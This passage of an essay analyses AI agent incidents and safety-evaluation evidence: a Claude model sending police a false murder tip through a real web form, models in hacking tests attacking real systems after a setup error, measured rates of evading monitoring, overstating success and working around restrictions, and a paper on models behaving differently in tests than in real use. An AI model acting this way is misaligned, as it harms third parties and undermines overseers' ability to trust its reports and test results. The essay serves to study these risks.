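Unclear instructions, rather than a goal or a habit, may explain some cases. Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by stating the permitted targets and actions more clearly, but real users give ambiguous instructions every day.

The best-publicised case fits the extended reading. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it came to a police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and several other things, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. It had apparently treated a real form as another exercise, and nothing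 suggests that it wanted to mislead the police.

### When a model thinks it is in a simulation

Anthropic had earlier disclosed four more serious incidents, which it found by scanning about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models were taking tests of their hacking ability. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let them attack real systems.

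The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, about one in 120 million, is not a useful estimate of the risk, because all four came from tests built by the same outside company, and very few of the other transcripts can have involved both instructions to attack and an accidental connection to the internet.

The false belief does not fully explain what happened. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. But the models never tried to do anything except solve the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. They seem to have pursued the task with too little regard for its effects, and there is no sign that the task had concealed a separate goal.

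### What ordinary use shows

Companies have given language models tools for searching the web, running programs and editing files, and large numbers of people now use these models without anything dramatic happening. This is evidence against the idea that every new option will reveal a disastrous goal. If a million independent sessions contained no major departure from intended behavior, an observer could be 95% confident that the rate for sessions of that kind was below about 3 in a million.

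Developers usually train models to use such tools before release, so many of them are not new options for the model. Ordinary users also rarely offer a model a chance to gain much by misbehaving.

Smaller departures are also more common than one might expect from the absence of disasters. Zhang found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of the coding sessions, and of overstating success in about 2%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings about its Mythos Preview model, gives a rate below 0.01% per completion (a single model output) for working around restrictions. If each output had an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, the chance of at least one in a session with 200 outputs would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The two sources cover different models and behaviours, but a rate that looks negligible per output can be noticeable over a whole task.

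*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to cues such as warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests, although Premise 5 might lead one to expect them to behave better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the purpose of the test changed them substantially, and the correct purpose and a false one moved them in opposite directions.

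The gaps were worst in the models that most often wrote wrong guesses about a test's purpose, so some apparent misconduct may come from misinterpreting the test. This is reassuring about these models and situations, but less so about testing, because a model whose behavior depends on its interpretation of a test's purpose could also behave better in a test than in real use.

Anthropic responded to the website incidents by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This prevents more false tips, but until Anthropic restores access, it cannot use those evaluations to see what Claude would do with the real internet.
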